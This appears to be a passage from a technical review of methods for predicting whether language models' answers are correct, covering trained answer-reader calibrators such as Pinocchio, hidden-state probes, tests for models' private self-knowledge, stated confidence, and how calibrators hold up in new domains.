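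Each training example contains a prompt with the answering model's name, the question, the full response and a query about whether the response is correct, followed by "yes" or "no". Fine-tuning trains the calibrator to predict only that last word. To score a new answer, the calibrator processes the prompt once, and the probability it assigns to "yes" is its estimate that the answer is correct.

Calibration depended heavily on batch size, the number of examples used in each training update. A predictor for Qwen2.5-7B had a calibration error of 0.025 with a batch size of 16 and 0.146 with a batch size of 1. The second version was slightly more accurate at classifying answers as right or wrong, so choosing by accuracy alone would have favored the version with worse calibration.

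For comparison, Xiao and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each answering model, using the same base model and procedure. On MMLU, the generalized calibrator had an average AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.825 for the separate predictors, and it was better for all eight models. On TriviaQA, the averages were 0.901 and 0.869. The generalized calibrator was also better on Spider, a test of translating questions into database queries. For Qwen2.5-7B, its AUROC on Spider was 0.891, compared with 0.838 for the separate predictor.

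Part of the generalized calibrator's advantage comes from training on about eight times as many graded answers as each separate predictor. When Xiao and colleagues trained both kinds until they began to overfit, the gap for Llama3.1-8B fell from 0.033 to 0.018. The rest may come from the greater variety of answers, because the calibrator's training data includes eight models' attempts at each question.

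Another baseline was P(True), introduced by Kadavath and colleagues. It is the probability that a model with no training for the task gives to "yes" when asked whether an answer is correct. The table shows AUROC on MMLU for five answering models, two of which were not included in the generalized calibrator's training.

| Answering model | In the pooled training data | P(True) | Predictor trained on this model alone | Generalized calibrator |
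|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | yes | 0.807 | 0.857 | 0.890 |
| Gemma3-27B | yes | 0.707 | 0.811 | 0.865 |
| Llama3-70B | yes | 0.584 | 0.803 | 0.849 |
| Phi-3-mini | no | 0.643 | 0.853 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-32B | no | 0.861 | 0.876 | 0.877 |

For both unseen models, the generalized calibrator did at least as well as a predictor trained on their answers. The result for Qwen3-32B is less impressive because the model's own P(True) scored only 0.016 lower than the calibrator. Qwen3-32B was also the only reasoning model among the five, so P(True) may be a much stronger baseline for reasoning models.

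The calibrator generally predicted correctness better for weaker models. Its AUROC on MMLU was 0.894 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.840 for Qwen2.5-72B. One likely reason is that an 8-billion-parameter calibrator can often detect a small model's mistakes using what the calibrator learned in training, but is less likely to do so for a model nine times its size.

Xiao and colleagues measured how much each part of the input contributes by training versions that received less of it:

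| Input | Predictor trained on one model | Generalized calibrator |
|---|---|---|
| Question and full response | 0.857 | 0.890 |
| Question and chosen option letter | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question only | 0.735 | 0.781 |

Reducing the response to its option letter lowered the generalized calibrator's performance by 0.038, and removing the letter lowered it by another 0.071. The researchers attribute the first loss to phrasing, such as the difference between "I believe the answer is 4" and "4". But the full responses averaged 198 tokens, and those to mathematics questions often contained long working. The calibrator could have used mistakes in that working as well as signs of doubt, and this experiment does not separate the two effects.

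Removing the answering model's name from the calibrator's input lowered AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847, although the calibrator's accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points. Xiao and colleagues tested this on the version that was given only the option letter, because a calibrator that reads full responses might identify the model from its writing style.

### Pinocchio

Hayes and colleagues applied the same approach to stronger models and harder questions. They trained Pinocchio on 32,419 graded responses from Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi 3, and from the weaker models GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B. More than half of the responses were answers to questions with images, so they started from Qwen3-VL-8B, which can process text and images. For questions without an image, they supplied a plain grey one.

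The prompt gives the name of the benchmark, the name of the answering model, the question and the answer. It ends by asking whether the answer is correct, with the options "(i) No" and "(ii) Yes". The calibrator computes a raw score, or logit, for each option's token and converts the two into a probability:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{e^{z_{ii}}}{e^{z_i} + e^{z_{ii}}}$$

The probability is 0.5 if the scores are equal and 0.73 if the score for "ii" is higher by 1. Other tokens do not enter the calculation.

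Hayes and colleagues compared Pinocchio with several simpler methods on 1,953 test responses:

| Method | AUROC | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw stated confidence | 0.610 | 0.299 | 0.326 |
| Stated confidence, Platt scaling | 0.610 | 0.034 | 0.232 |
| Stated confidence, isotonic regression | 0.644 | 0.009 | 0.231 |
| Stated confidence and answer length | 0.649 | 0.021 | 0.229 |
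| GPT-5-mini as an untrained judge | 0.532 | 0.110 | 0.257 |
| Pinocchio | 0.863 | 0.107 | 0.164 |

Platt scaling and isotonic regression recalibrate scores by fitting an S-shaped curve and a series of rising steps, respectively. They can give a weak signal a lower calibration error than Pinocchio's by moving every score towards the average accuracy, which was about 53% here. The recalibrated signals had Brier scores of about 0.23, only slightly better than the 0.25 of a predictor that always outputs 0.53, whereas Pinocchio scored 0.164. The table shows Pinocchio's figures before any recalibration.

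The comparison with stated confidence seems to cover only the three weaker models, since the breakdown by model includes no others. Pinocchio's AUROC was between 0.852 and 0.862 for the four stronger models, but the only baseline for them was answer length, at 0.595. It is therefore unclear whether Pinocchio also beats the stated confidence of a model such as Claude Fable 5.

The size of the calibrator made almost no difference. On held-out answers from the four stronger models, AUROC was 0.859 for the 8-billion-parameter version and 0.861 for the 0.8-billion-parameter version, which the researchers tested only on text. The amount of training data mattered much more, although 5,000 examples were enough to reach 96% of the full performance. A model with 0.8 billion parameters is unlikely to know the answers to olympiad mathematics problems or expert-level science questions, so the smaller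 version's success suggests that Pinocchio relies less on knowing the right answer than on patterns in the questions and responses.

Hayes and colleagues then tested Pinocchio on thirteen models absent from its training, leaving the model's name out of the prompt. Eight of the thirteen were open models with at most 32 billion parameters. AUROC averaged 0.814 and ranged from 0.783 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.863 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was 0.804 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released after the researchers had trained Pinocchio.

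This transfer depended on the weaker models in the training data. On eleven of the unseen models, a version trained only on the four stronger models' answers had an average AUROC of 0.649. Adding GPT-5-mini's answers raised it to 0.778, and adding those of GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 raised it to 0.814. A calibrator trained only on the best models' answers is therefore a poor choice for judging a small open model.

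### What Pinocchio has learned

Pinocchio's prompt includes the benchmark's name, which a real user's question does not. A predictor that used only each benchmark's average accuracy would reach a pooled AUROC of about 0.75. When Hayes and colleagues removed the names of both the benchmark and the answering model, AUROC fell from 0.863 to 0.813. Removing only the model's name lowered it to 0.850, so most of the loss came from removing the benchmark's name. The 0.813 figure is a better guide to performance in deployment, but it may still be too high because a question's wording can reveal its benchmark.

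The researchers also blanked out the question. AUROC fell only to 0.805, which they took as evidence that Pinocchio reads the answer. But they changed nothing else in the prompt, so the calibrator still had the benchmark's name and could have used that benchmark's typical accuracy.

Results for LLaMA-3.1-8B, one of the unseen models, show how large this effect can be. The test had 100 questions from each of seven benchmarks, on which the model's accuracy ranged from 2% to 53%. Pinocchio's pooled AUROC was 0.811. Using each benchmark's published accuracy as the prediction for all of its questions would score 0.810. Within the seven benchmarks, Pinocchio's AUROC averages about 0.745, compared with 0.5 for this baseline, so its predictions do contain information beyond which benchmark a question comes from. That average is uncertain because three of the benchmarks had six or fewer right answers.

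Pinocchio's AUROC of 0.726 on the 397 questions where the answering models disagreed is stronger evidence that it uses the answer. But that score could still reflect the model's name in the prompt, since Claude Fable 5 is more likely to be right than GPT-5-mini. Hayes and colleagues therefore kept each name and swapped in other models' answers to the same question. Over 14,687 combinations, Pinocchio's scores predicted whether the swapped-in answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.705.

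This rules out the name as the main explanation, but not the writing style. If stronger models write in a recognizable way, a calibrator could score their answers higher based on style alone. Comparing several answers by one model to the same question would test this, because the style would be constant.

Hayes and colleagues also tested whether Pinocchio uses expressions of doubt as a shortcut. They removed hedges such as "maybe" and "I think" from every response, then separately added them. AUROC changed by less than 0.02 in both cases, and adding hedges lowered the predicted probability by an average of 0.056, so Pinocchio does more than count these words. It could still respond to subtler signs of doubt, and they report that it is weakest on the hardest benchmarks, where even correct answers contain many qualifications.

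Pinocchio's worst mistakes also suggest that it depends on how an answer sounds. In the main test, it gave a probability above 0.9 to 48 wrong answers, many of which were plausible and well written but misdescribed an image. It gave a probability below 0.1 to 68 right answers, many of them very short or in an unusual format. When the researchers applied it to single steps of reasoning, its AUROC was only 0.53, so a reviewer cannot use it to find where an answer went wrong.

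### Running costs

A probe needs the least computation of any calibrator if the hidden states are available, because the language model has already computed them. An answer reader has to process the question and answer from the beginning, and an 8-billion-parameter reader uses roughly 8 billion weights for each token. Answer readers are still fast in practice. Hayes and colleagues report about 0.1 seconds per answer on one GPU, and Xiao and colleagues report 0.125 seconds. Pinocchio's 0.8-billion-parameter version needs about a tenth of the computation of the larger version.

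Fine-tuning also takes little compute. Pinocchio took two to three hours to train on four GPUs. Builders can avoid training by putting past graded answers into the prompt of a larger model, but each prediction then takes more compute. Xiao and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the five most similar examples and let it reason before stating a probability. This took about 2.6 seconds per answer, roughly twenty times as long as their trained calibrator. It was also less accurate at predicting whether Gemma3-27B's MMLU answers were correct, with an AUROC of 0.796, compared with 0.865 for the trained calibrator.

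Repeated sampling takes even more compute. This method runs the answering model on the same question several times and treats disagreement among the answers as a sign of error. It needs no graded answers, but it typically requires five to ten full responses, each of which may include long reasoning. On the seven-benchmark test with LLaMA-3.1-8B, Hayes and colleagues drew ten responses per question and tried several ways of measuring disagreement. The best had a pooled AUROC of 0.574, compared with Pinocchio's 0.811. Drawing 20 or 40 responses did not improve the results for semantic entropy, which groups the responses by meaning.

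The pooled scores exaggerate this gap, because repeated sampling receives no information about which benchmarks are hard. When scores are computed within each of the seven benchmarks and then averaged, the same sampling method scores about 0.63 and Pinocchio about 0.745. Sampling works better when answers are short. Semantic entropy reached 0.740 on TriviaQA, where it is easy to tell whether two answers agree. On long problems, the model often repeated the same wrong reasoning, and the software that compared responses could not reliably detect whether two long answers meant the same thing.

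## Whether a model's internals reveal errors that outsiders cannot see

A probe uses a model's hidden states, which only someone running the model can obtain, but the information in them may be available elsewhere. For example, when a language model processes a question about an obscure football match, its hidden state may reflect that the topic is obscure. This information is public, because any other model could infer it from the text. The hidden state may also reflect whether this model recalled the score, which is private information. Only private information gives an advantage to someone with access to the model's internals.

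A high AUROC does not show whether a probe has used information specific to the model or only the difficulty of the question, which other models can also estimate. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025), linear probes on hidden states predicted human difficulty ratings for competition mathematics problems, with a correlation of 0.88 for both a Llama-based model with 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5-72B. Such a probe could predict mistakes well, but access to one model's hidden states would give no advantage over access to the other's.

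How well outsiders can predict a model's correctness also depends on the domain. In *HARISSA* (2026), a small classifier that read only the question predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.74 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but only 0.53 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. A probe on the answering model's hidden states, taken before it answered, did better on every task. The hidden states may contain information that outsiders cannot see, or a large language model may just understand questions better than a small classifier does.

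A fairer comparison also bases the outside predictor on a capable model. Researchers record which questions the answering model gets right, then train one predictor on that model's internals and another on the internals of a second model given the same questions. Both predictors are trained on the answering model's results, so both can learn, for example, that it is weak at chemistry. If the predictor built on the answering model still does better, and the second model is not simply worse at understanding questions, the difference is evidence that the answering model's internals contain information about its errors that outsiders cannot see.

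Probes of a model's internals are best compared with outside predictors before the model answers, because an outside model that sees the answer can spot a mistake just by knowing the correct one. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) recommends early prediction for this reason. It also argues that earlier probe studies, including Azaria and Mitchell's, overestimated models' self-awareness because patterns in the questions accounted for some of the probes' success.

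### Swapping models

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues studied two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different training data. Model A trained on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, and Model B trained on one copy of it mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. The researchers fine-tuned each model to predict P(IK), its own chance of answering a trivia question correctly, and compared the predictions on questions that only one of the models got right.

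| Questions | Mean prediction by A | Mean prediction by B |
|---|---|---|
| 650 that A alone answered correctly | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| 826 that B alone answered correctly | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model gave higher probabilities to the questions only it got right, by 0.055 for A and 0.068 for B. But each had trained on its own results. If A's training data covered some subjects better than B's, an outsider could have learned that from A's graded answers.

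A second experiment separated the two explanations. The researchers trained two predictors of model A's results, one starting from model A and the other from model B, then did the same for model B's results. The table gives the AUROC followed by the Brier score.

| | Predicting A's results | Predicting B's results |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from A | 0.8633 / 0.1491 | 0.8460 / 0.1582 |
| Starting from B | 0.8631 / 0.1497 | 0.8717 / 0.1443 |

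Predictors that started from model B had an AUROC 0.026 higher on B's answers than those that started from model A, but the two did equally well on A's answers. This may be because B was a slightly better starting point in general. Averaging over both models' answers cancels out any such general advantage. Predictors that started from the model they were judging had an average AUROC of 0.868, compared with 0.855 for the others, a difference of about 0.013.

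Xiao and colleagues ran a similar experiment with much larger models. They fine-tuned Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own and each other's results on MMLU, both with and without seeing the answer. The table shows AUROC.

| Predictor | Llama's results, question only | Qwen's results, question only | Llama's results, with answer | Qwen's results, with answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.732 | 0.788 | 0.784 |
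| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 | 0.763 | 0.875 | 0.838 |

Llama was no better than Qwen at predicting whether Llama's answers were correct. When the predictors could see the answer, Qwen was much better, probably because it could answer more of the questions correctly itself. Qwen scored 83.5% on MMLU and Llama 78.3%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no special information about their own correctness, and that the predictor's strength matters more.

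The paper's question-only results do not rule out a small amount of private information. Qwen beat Llama by 0.031 when predicting whether Qwen's answers were correct, and by 0.006 when predicting whether Llama's were. The same averaging as before gives an own-model advantage of about 0.013, and two pairs of smaller models in the paper give 0.009 and 0.005. All three advantages are positive, but they are too small to trust. The paper reports two results for Qwen2.5-7B predicting itself, 0.719 and 0.730, so variation between training runs could account for the whole effect.

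### How agreement hides private information

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that such tests can miss private information because models tend to get the same questions right. As a result, a signal that one model has recalled a fact also predicts that another model has too.

Suppose models A and B answer the same 100 questions. Both are right on 40 and wrong on another 40. Of the remaining 20, only A is right on 10 and only B is right on the other 10, so their results agree on 80% of the questions. A's hidden state signals whether A recalled the fact, and this signal is accurate for 80% of the questions in each of these four groups. B's hidden state signals perfectly whether B recalled the fact but contains no information about A's memory.

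We want to predict which of A's answers are right. A's signal is positive for 40 of its 50 right answers and 10 of its 50 wrong ones. Out of 2,500 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, it ranks 40 × 40 = 1,600 correctly and ties on 800. Counting each tie as half, its AUROC is (1,600 + 400)/2,500 = 0.80. B's signal is positive for the questions B got right, which are also 40 of those A got right and 10 of those A got wrong. Its AUROC is therefore also 0.80, and the private information in A's hidden state appears to give no advantage.

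The disagreement subset consists of the 20 questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. On this subset, A's signal still has an AUROC of 0.80. B's signal is positive for every question A gets wrong and negative for every question A gets right, so its AUROC is 0.

Ashuach and colleagues applied this method to Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used three sets of factual questions (TriviaQA, Mintaka and HotpotQA) and two sets of mathematics problems (MATH and GSM1K). They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each question in every fifth layer. For each model, they trained logistic-regression probes to predict whether its answers were correct. Self-probes used the model's own hidden states, while external probes used those of the other two models and an embedding model.

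The researchers trained the probes on all kinds of questions and used the disagreement subset only for testing. An external probe trained only on disagreements could have done well by predicting whether the other model was right and reversing that prediction, because in those cases the answering model is right exactly when the other model is wrong.

The agreement rate, averaged over the pairs of models, ranged from 72% to 83% across datasets. On the full test sets, only Gemma's self-probes beat the best external probe on factual questions, by 0.017 to 0.021 AUROC. Gemma's hidden states were usually also the best predictors of the other models' results, so its self-probes may have led because Gemma represents the questions better.

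On the disagreement subset, the self-probe beat the best external probe in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, by 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC, and every difference was statistically significant. Small neural networks gave the same pattern as the linear probes. The advantage cannot be explained by one model having better representations overall, because each model's hidden states were the best for predicting that model's own results.

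Ashuach and colleagues summarize the factual advantage as about 5%. This matches the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the self-probe covers:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{self}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{external}}}{1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{external}}}$$

For Gemma on TriviaQA, the self-probe led the external probe by 0.034, and the external probe scored about 0.50, so the gap closed was 0.034/0.50, or 6.8%. The nine values range from 3.2% to 6.8% and average 4.5%. The average difference in AUROC was only 0.022, so the 5% does not mean a gain of 0.05 AUROC.

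The self-probes' AUROC on the disagreement subset was low, between about 0.50 and 0.57 when calculated from the reported differences. These figures are averages over all layers, including early ones where the self-probe had no advantage. The advantage appeared between a quarter and two-fifths of the way through the models and grew in later layers, which fits the idea that the model retrieves the fact as it processes the question. In the best layers, the self-probe's advantage was between 0.030 and 0.081 across the three models.

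The disagreement subset is useful for detecting private information but not for measuring its practical value. As the worked example shows, restricting the test to disagreements reverses the outsider's useful signal, because the outside model's success now always means that the answering model failed. This probably lowers the external probes' scores and widens the gap. The full test sets are a better guide to the practical benefit, because a deployer's questions would include the large majority on which models agree. On the full sets, the self-probe's average lead on factual questions was only 0.003.

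### Why mathematics gave a different result

The self-probes had no advantage on MATH even when the models disagreed. Their AUROC was 0.004 to 0.011 lower than that of the best external probe. On GSM1K, the difference ranged from −0.060 to 0.012, but each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 questions, so those results are much less certain.

Ashuach and colleagues suggest that success in mathematics depends on the structure of the problem, which any capable model can detect, whereas factual recall depends on what each model has memorized. An experiment partly supports this. The researchers gave the answering model only the names and nouns from each question and trained probes on the resulting hidden states. The probes kept 54% of their above-chance performance on Mintaka and about three-quarters on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, but fell to chance on GSM1K. The exception was MATH, where the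 probes also kept about three-quarters, possibly because terms such as "eigenvalue" indicate how advanced a problem is.

Timing could also explain the result. A factual answer ended within 32 tokens of the point where the probes took their reading, but the models could write up to 2,048 tokens of working on a mathematics problem. More of the outcome may therefore still have been undecided at that point. Private information could appear later, although by then an outsider may be able to read the working.

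*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) tested this later stage on reasoning problems, using an analysis fixed in advance. Summaries of how the model's internal activity changed as it reasoned added no detectable AUROC to a baseline that used only the problem's difficulty. A further search between 128 and 2,048 tokens into the reasoning found no point where they helped. The researchers also reproduced an earlier positive result, but it fell to chance when they compared different attempts at the same problem. Kirin did find a signal when it compared attempts at the same logic question, but a classifier that read the model's first words found it equally well.

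### What models can say about themselves

A model could contain private information without being able to use it when someone asks how confident it is. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting tested the confidence that models express in words. They asked 20 models from seven developers whether they could answer each question, and accepted only yes or no. The questions came from six benchmarks covering general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific coding.

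On factual questions, the models' replies tended to follow the same ranking of difficulty, and differed mainly in how hard a question had to be before the reply was no. On a general-knowledge test made by removing the passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, a single shared difficulty scale accounted for about 55% of the variation in confidence. This scale had a correlation of 0.59 with actual difficulty over all questions, but only 0.23 after the researchers removed questions on which nearly all the models had the same result or gave the same reply.

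Moran and Whiting then tested whether the more confident of two models was more likely to be right. Suppose Claude predicts that it can answer a question and Gemini predicts that it cannot. If their confidence reflects private information, Claude should be right and Gemini wrong more often than the reverse. They compared every pair of models this way and summarized the results with a rank correlation, which is positive if the more confident model tends to do better and zero if confidence and performance are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.037 on the SQuAD questions and 0.025 on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems.

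Even these small correlations can arise without knowledge of individual questions. If a strong model usually answers yes and a weak model usually answers no, the more confident model will tend to be right. When the researchers compared only models with similar accuracy, the correlation disappeared on every benchmark except MATH.

On MATH, the average correlation was 0.072, and it remained when the models were equally accurate. It came almost entirely from pairs of one reasoning model and one non-reasoning model, which had a median correlation of 0.129. Neither pairs of reasoning models nor pairs of non-reasoning models showed a significant correlation. The reasoning models often worked through the problem before saying whether they could solve it, so their confidence reflected an actual attempt.

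In six of seven combinations of model and benchmark, the average confidence reported across all the models predicted a model's results better than that model's own replies did, even when it was asked 20 times. For Claude 3 Haiku on the SQuAD questions, the AUROC was 0.750 for the average and 0.622 for its own replies.

The pairwise test uses only yes-or-no answers, so it cannot measure relative confidence when both models say yes. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) used confidence ratings instead and found a weak private signal. On questions about obscure subjects, models gave slightly higher ratings when they had known the specific fact. The correlation was 0.134, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. Within this group, confidence was unrelated to how obscure the subject was, so the models were not just reacting to fame.

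Moran and Whiting's results are compatible with those of Ashuach and colleagues because a probe trained on thousands of graded answers can detect a weak pattern in the hidden states even if that pattern has little effect on the model's output.

Studies of whether models can predict or explain their own behaviour also conflict. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanations of its own behaviour helped others predict that behaviour better than explanations by other models did, even when the other models were stronger. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were no better at learning to predict their own behaviour than at learning to predict each other's. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a possible explanation from Song and colleagues, who argue that models predict similar models better and that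 a model's success at predicting itself is just the extreme case of this.

The same argument could apply to the probe results. The main external probes used models from other developers. A close relative of the answering model might have memorized many of the same facts, so its hidden states could reveal much of the information that seems private to the answering model in these comparisons.

### Larger models

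Ashuach and colleagues repeated their experiment with Qwen3-32B. On the disagreement subset, the model's self-probe had a statistically significant advantage on TriviaQA (0.022) and HotpotQA (0.015), but no advantage on Mintaka. On the full test sets, the self-probe did slightly worse than the best external probe on all three datasets. The small factual advantage therefore seems to persist at 32 billion parameters, though less consistently.

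No one appears to have published a repeat of the disagreement test on a larger model's hidden states. Xiao and colleagues used models with more than 70 billion parameters, but scored them on all questions together, so agreement between models could have hidden an advantage. The effect of model size on the result is also hard to predict. A larger model stores more facts, which may leave fewer questions where its stored facts differ from those of other models, but the remaining differences might be easier to detect in its hidden states.

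Studies of frontier models have so far relied on what the models write. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested twelve model configurations, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. On a test of capability, each model saw the exact questions and predicted its accuracy in each subject. These predictions correlated with the actual results at 0.43 on average. The correlation was 0.40 for predictions about capable AI agents in general, and 0.62 for the average of the other models' predictions about themselves. But only about 4% of the reliable variation between subjects was specific to one model, so there was very little self-knowledge to detect. Averaging over a subject also hides whether a model recalled a particular fact.

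In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) estimated confidence for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-397B and two Gemini models from a record of how each model had done on similar tasks when its confidence was similar. A record borrowed from another model usually worked almost as well, but it failed where the two models made different mistakes. Large models therefore make some errors that another model's record cannot predict. However, the method uses no hidden states, and a deployer can build the same record by grading the model's answers. Knowledge specific to one model is therefore not necessarily available only to its provider, which bears on who should own the calibrator.

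## How calibrators fare in domains they were not trained on

Most of the scores so far come from tests on the same kinds of questions that the calibrator was trained on. Deployers can rarely count on getting only those kinds of questions. A hospital, for example, might take a calibrator trained on trivia and exam questions and apply it to summaries of patient records. Researchers call a test out of domain when the calibrator's training did not include that subject, task or answer format. These changes vary widely in size, so an out-of-domain score means little without knowing what changed.

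### Kinds of shift and kinds of failure

The mildest change is usually a new subject with the same form of question, such as Olympic medals instead of general trivia. A bigger change is a new task, such as summarizing news articles instead of answering questions. Answers may also get longer and mix true and false claims, so they are no longer simply right or wrong. Users may write in another language. These changes often occur together. Summaries differ from trivia answers in task, length and difficulty, so a calibrator's low score on summaries could be due to any of these differences.

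In a new domain, a calibrator may no longer rank correct answers above incorrect ones, or it may still rank them well but assign the wrong probabilities. Suppose a calibrator gives 0.9 to answers that sound certain and 0.5 to hesitant ones, and both figures were accurate on its training questions. On harder questions, perhaps only 60% of the certain answers and 20% of the hesitant ones are right. The calibrator still ranks the answers usefully, but every probability is 0.3 too high. Recalibrating on a modest number of graded answers from the new domain is enough to correct this. If instead 40% of both kinds were right, the ranking would be worthless, and the deployer would need new training data or a different signal.

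### Answer readers on unseen benchmarks

Xiao and colleagues give the clearest example of a calibrator that still ranks answers well in a new domain but whose probabilities become less accurate. They trained their generalized calibrator on MMLU answers and tested it on the open-ended questions of TriviaQA. Its AUROC was 0.896, about the same as the 0.895 of a predictor trained on TriviaQA, but its calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for that predictor.

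Recalibration on 5% of the TriviaQA data, roughly 700 graded answers, cut the error to 0.031 and left the AUROC unchanged. It also raised the share of answers that the calibrator classified correctly from 82.8% to 84.4%, matching the predictor trained on TriviaQA. The share rose because the cut-off between "right" and "wrong" fell at a better point in the ranking of answers, which had not itself improved.

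The comparison slightly favors the transferred calibrator, because it was trained on data from eight models and the other calibrator on data from only one. A generalized calibrator trained on TriviaQA averaged 0.901 across the eight models, so the change of dataset probably lowered the score slightly. The transferred calibrator still ranked answers much better than P(True), the untrained baseline, which scored 0.839.

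Hayes and colleagues ran a similar test on Pinocchio by excluding some benchmarks from its training. AUROC on those benchmarks was 0.875, compared with 0.877 when the training included them. The loss was very small, but so was the shift, because the excluded benchmarks came from the same collection as the rest. The calibrator had still trained on difficult test questions with short reference answers.

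Answer readers may have an advantage over probes in new domains because they start from a language model already trained on text about many subjects, whereas a linear probe has only the weights it learned from its training answers. Neither of these tests tried an answer reader on a distant task such as summarization, so they do not show how far the advantage extends.

### New subjects

Probes have also done well when only the subject changes. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained their difference-of-means probe on TriviaQA and applied it, unchanged, to five other sets of questions. Three were narrow factual sets about which country a city is in, when a notable person was born, and which country won a particular Olympic event. The fourth contained simple sums, such as 5 plus 2, and the fifth was GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems that take several steps.

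The table compares the probe with a logistic regression on question embeddings, also trained on TriviaQA, and with the answering model's stated confidence, which needs no training. It shows AUROC averaged over six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

| Test questions | Embedding predictor | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Notable people | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
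| Cities | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Olympic medals | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| GSM8K | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

On TriviaQA itself, the embedding predictor beat the probe for five of the six models. On the three factual sets, the probe was best in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and subject. The exception was Qwen 2.5 7B on medals, where the embedding predictor scored 0.622 and the probe 0.586. A builder who tested only on TriviaQA would therefore have chosen the wrong method for the factual sets.

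A likely reason is that an embedding predictor learns which trivia topics the model often gets wrong, which helps little in predicting whether the model will correctly name the country Hungerford is in. The model's hidden state may reflect whether it learned about the town in training, but the researchers did not test whether a probe on another language model would do as well.

No method predicted correctness well on GSM8K. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.60 across the six models, and training it on more trivia questions did not help. The same probe scored between 0.78 and 0.86 on simple arithmetic, so numbers alone cannot explain the failure. The hidden states did contain relevant information, since probes trained on GSM8K predicted success on it reasonably well. The direction that separates right from wrong answers on word problems seems to differ from the one for trivia.

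Directions learned on the smaller datasets were mostly at right angles to each other, apart from those for cities and people. Only some of these narrow probes worked on other subjects. The TriviaQA probe transferred best overall, probably because a varied set of questions leaves fewer peculiarities for a probe to pick up. Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model, gave good results across the most pairs of training and test sets, but one large model is not enough to establish a trend.

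Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did not compare their probe with token probability. The probe makes its prediction before the model generates an answer, when there are no token probabilities to use, so the omission makes sense for an operator who wants to avoid running a model that will fail. A deployer who can wait for the answer can also use its token probabilities without extra computation. The probe outperformed stated confidence, but that does not show it would outperform token probability.

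### New tasks

*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) included token probability and reached a far more pessimistic conclusion. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues trained over 2,000 probes and built ProbeDrift, a set of tests that applies the same probes under five degrees of shift. Three of the six test sets had short answers (TriviaQA, CoQA and the science questions of SciQ), and three had long ones (PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research, and two sets of news articles to summarize). Most experiments used 1,800 training examples, so differences in the amount of data could not explain the results.

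They scored the probes with the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which suits answers that are partly right. Imagine discarding answers one at a time, starting with the one the calibrator trusts least, and tracking the average quality of those that remain. A good calibrator makes this average rise quickly. If A is the area under the resulting curve, then:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{calibrator}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

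A PRR of 1 means the calibrator discards answers in the best possible order, 0 means it does no better than discarding at random, and a negative value means it does worse.

For example, a calibrator might rank four answers that are, from most to least trusted, right, wrong, right and wrong. If the least trusted answers are discarded first, the share of right answers among those left is 0.5 with none discarded, 0.67 with one, 0.5 with two and 1 with three, which averages 0.67. A perfect order gives 0.5, 0.67, 1 and 1, an average of 0.79, and a random order averages 0.5. The PRR is therefore (0.67 − 0.5)/(0.79 − 0.5), or about 0.57. The AUROC of the same ranking is 0.75, because three of the four pairs of a right and a wrong answer are in the correct order. PRR values therefore look low to a reader used to AUROC.

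The main probe was Azaria and Mitchell's small neural network, applied to hidden states from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the answer's tokens. The untrained baseline was token probability. Each column of the table shows PRR averaged over three test sets.

| Probe's training data | Probe, short answers | Token probability, short answers | Probe, long answers | Token probability, long answers |
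|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.32 | −0.01 |
| Several other datasets, including the same task | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.04 | −0.01 |

On short answers, the probe beat token probability only when it had trained on the dataset it was tested on. For Gemma-2-9B it scored lower even then, at 0.58 compared with 0.64, and under the four shifts it scored between 0.11 and 0.35. Stacey and colleagues tested eleven trained methods, four of which combined a probe with token probability. Across both models and all four shifts, the only result on short answers that beat token probability was 0.59, from a combined method for Llama under the mildest shift.

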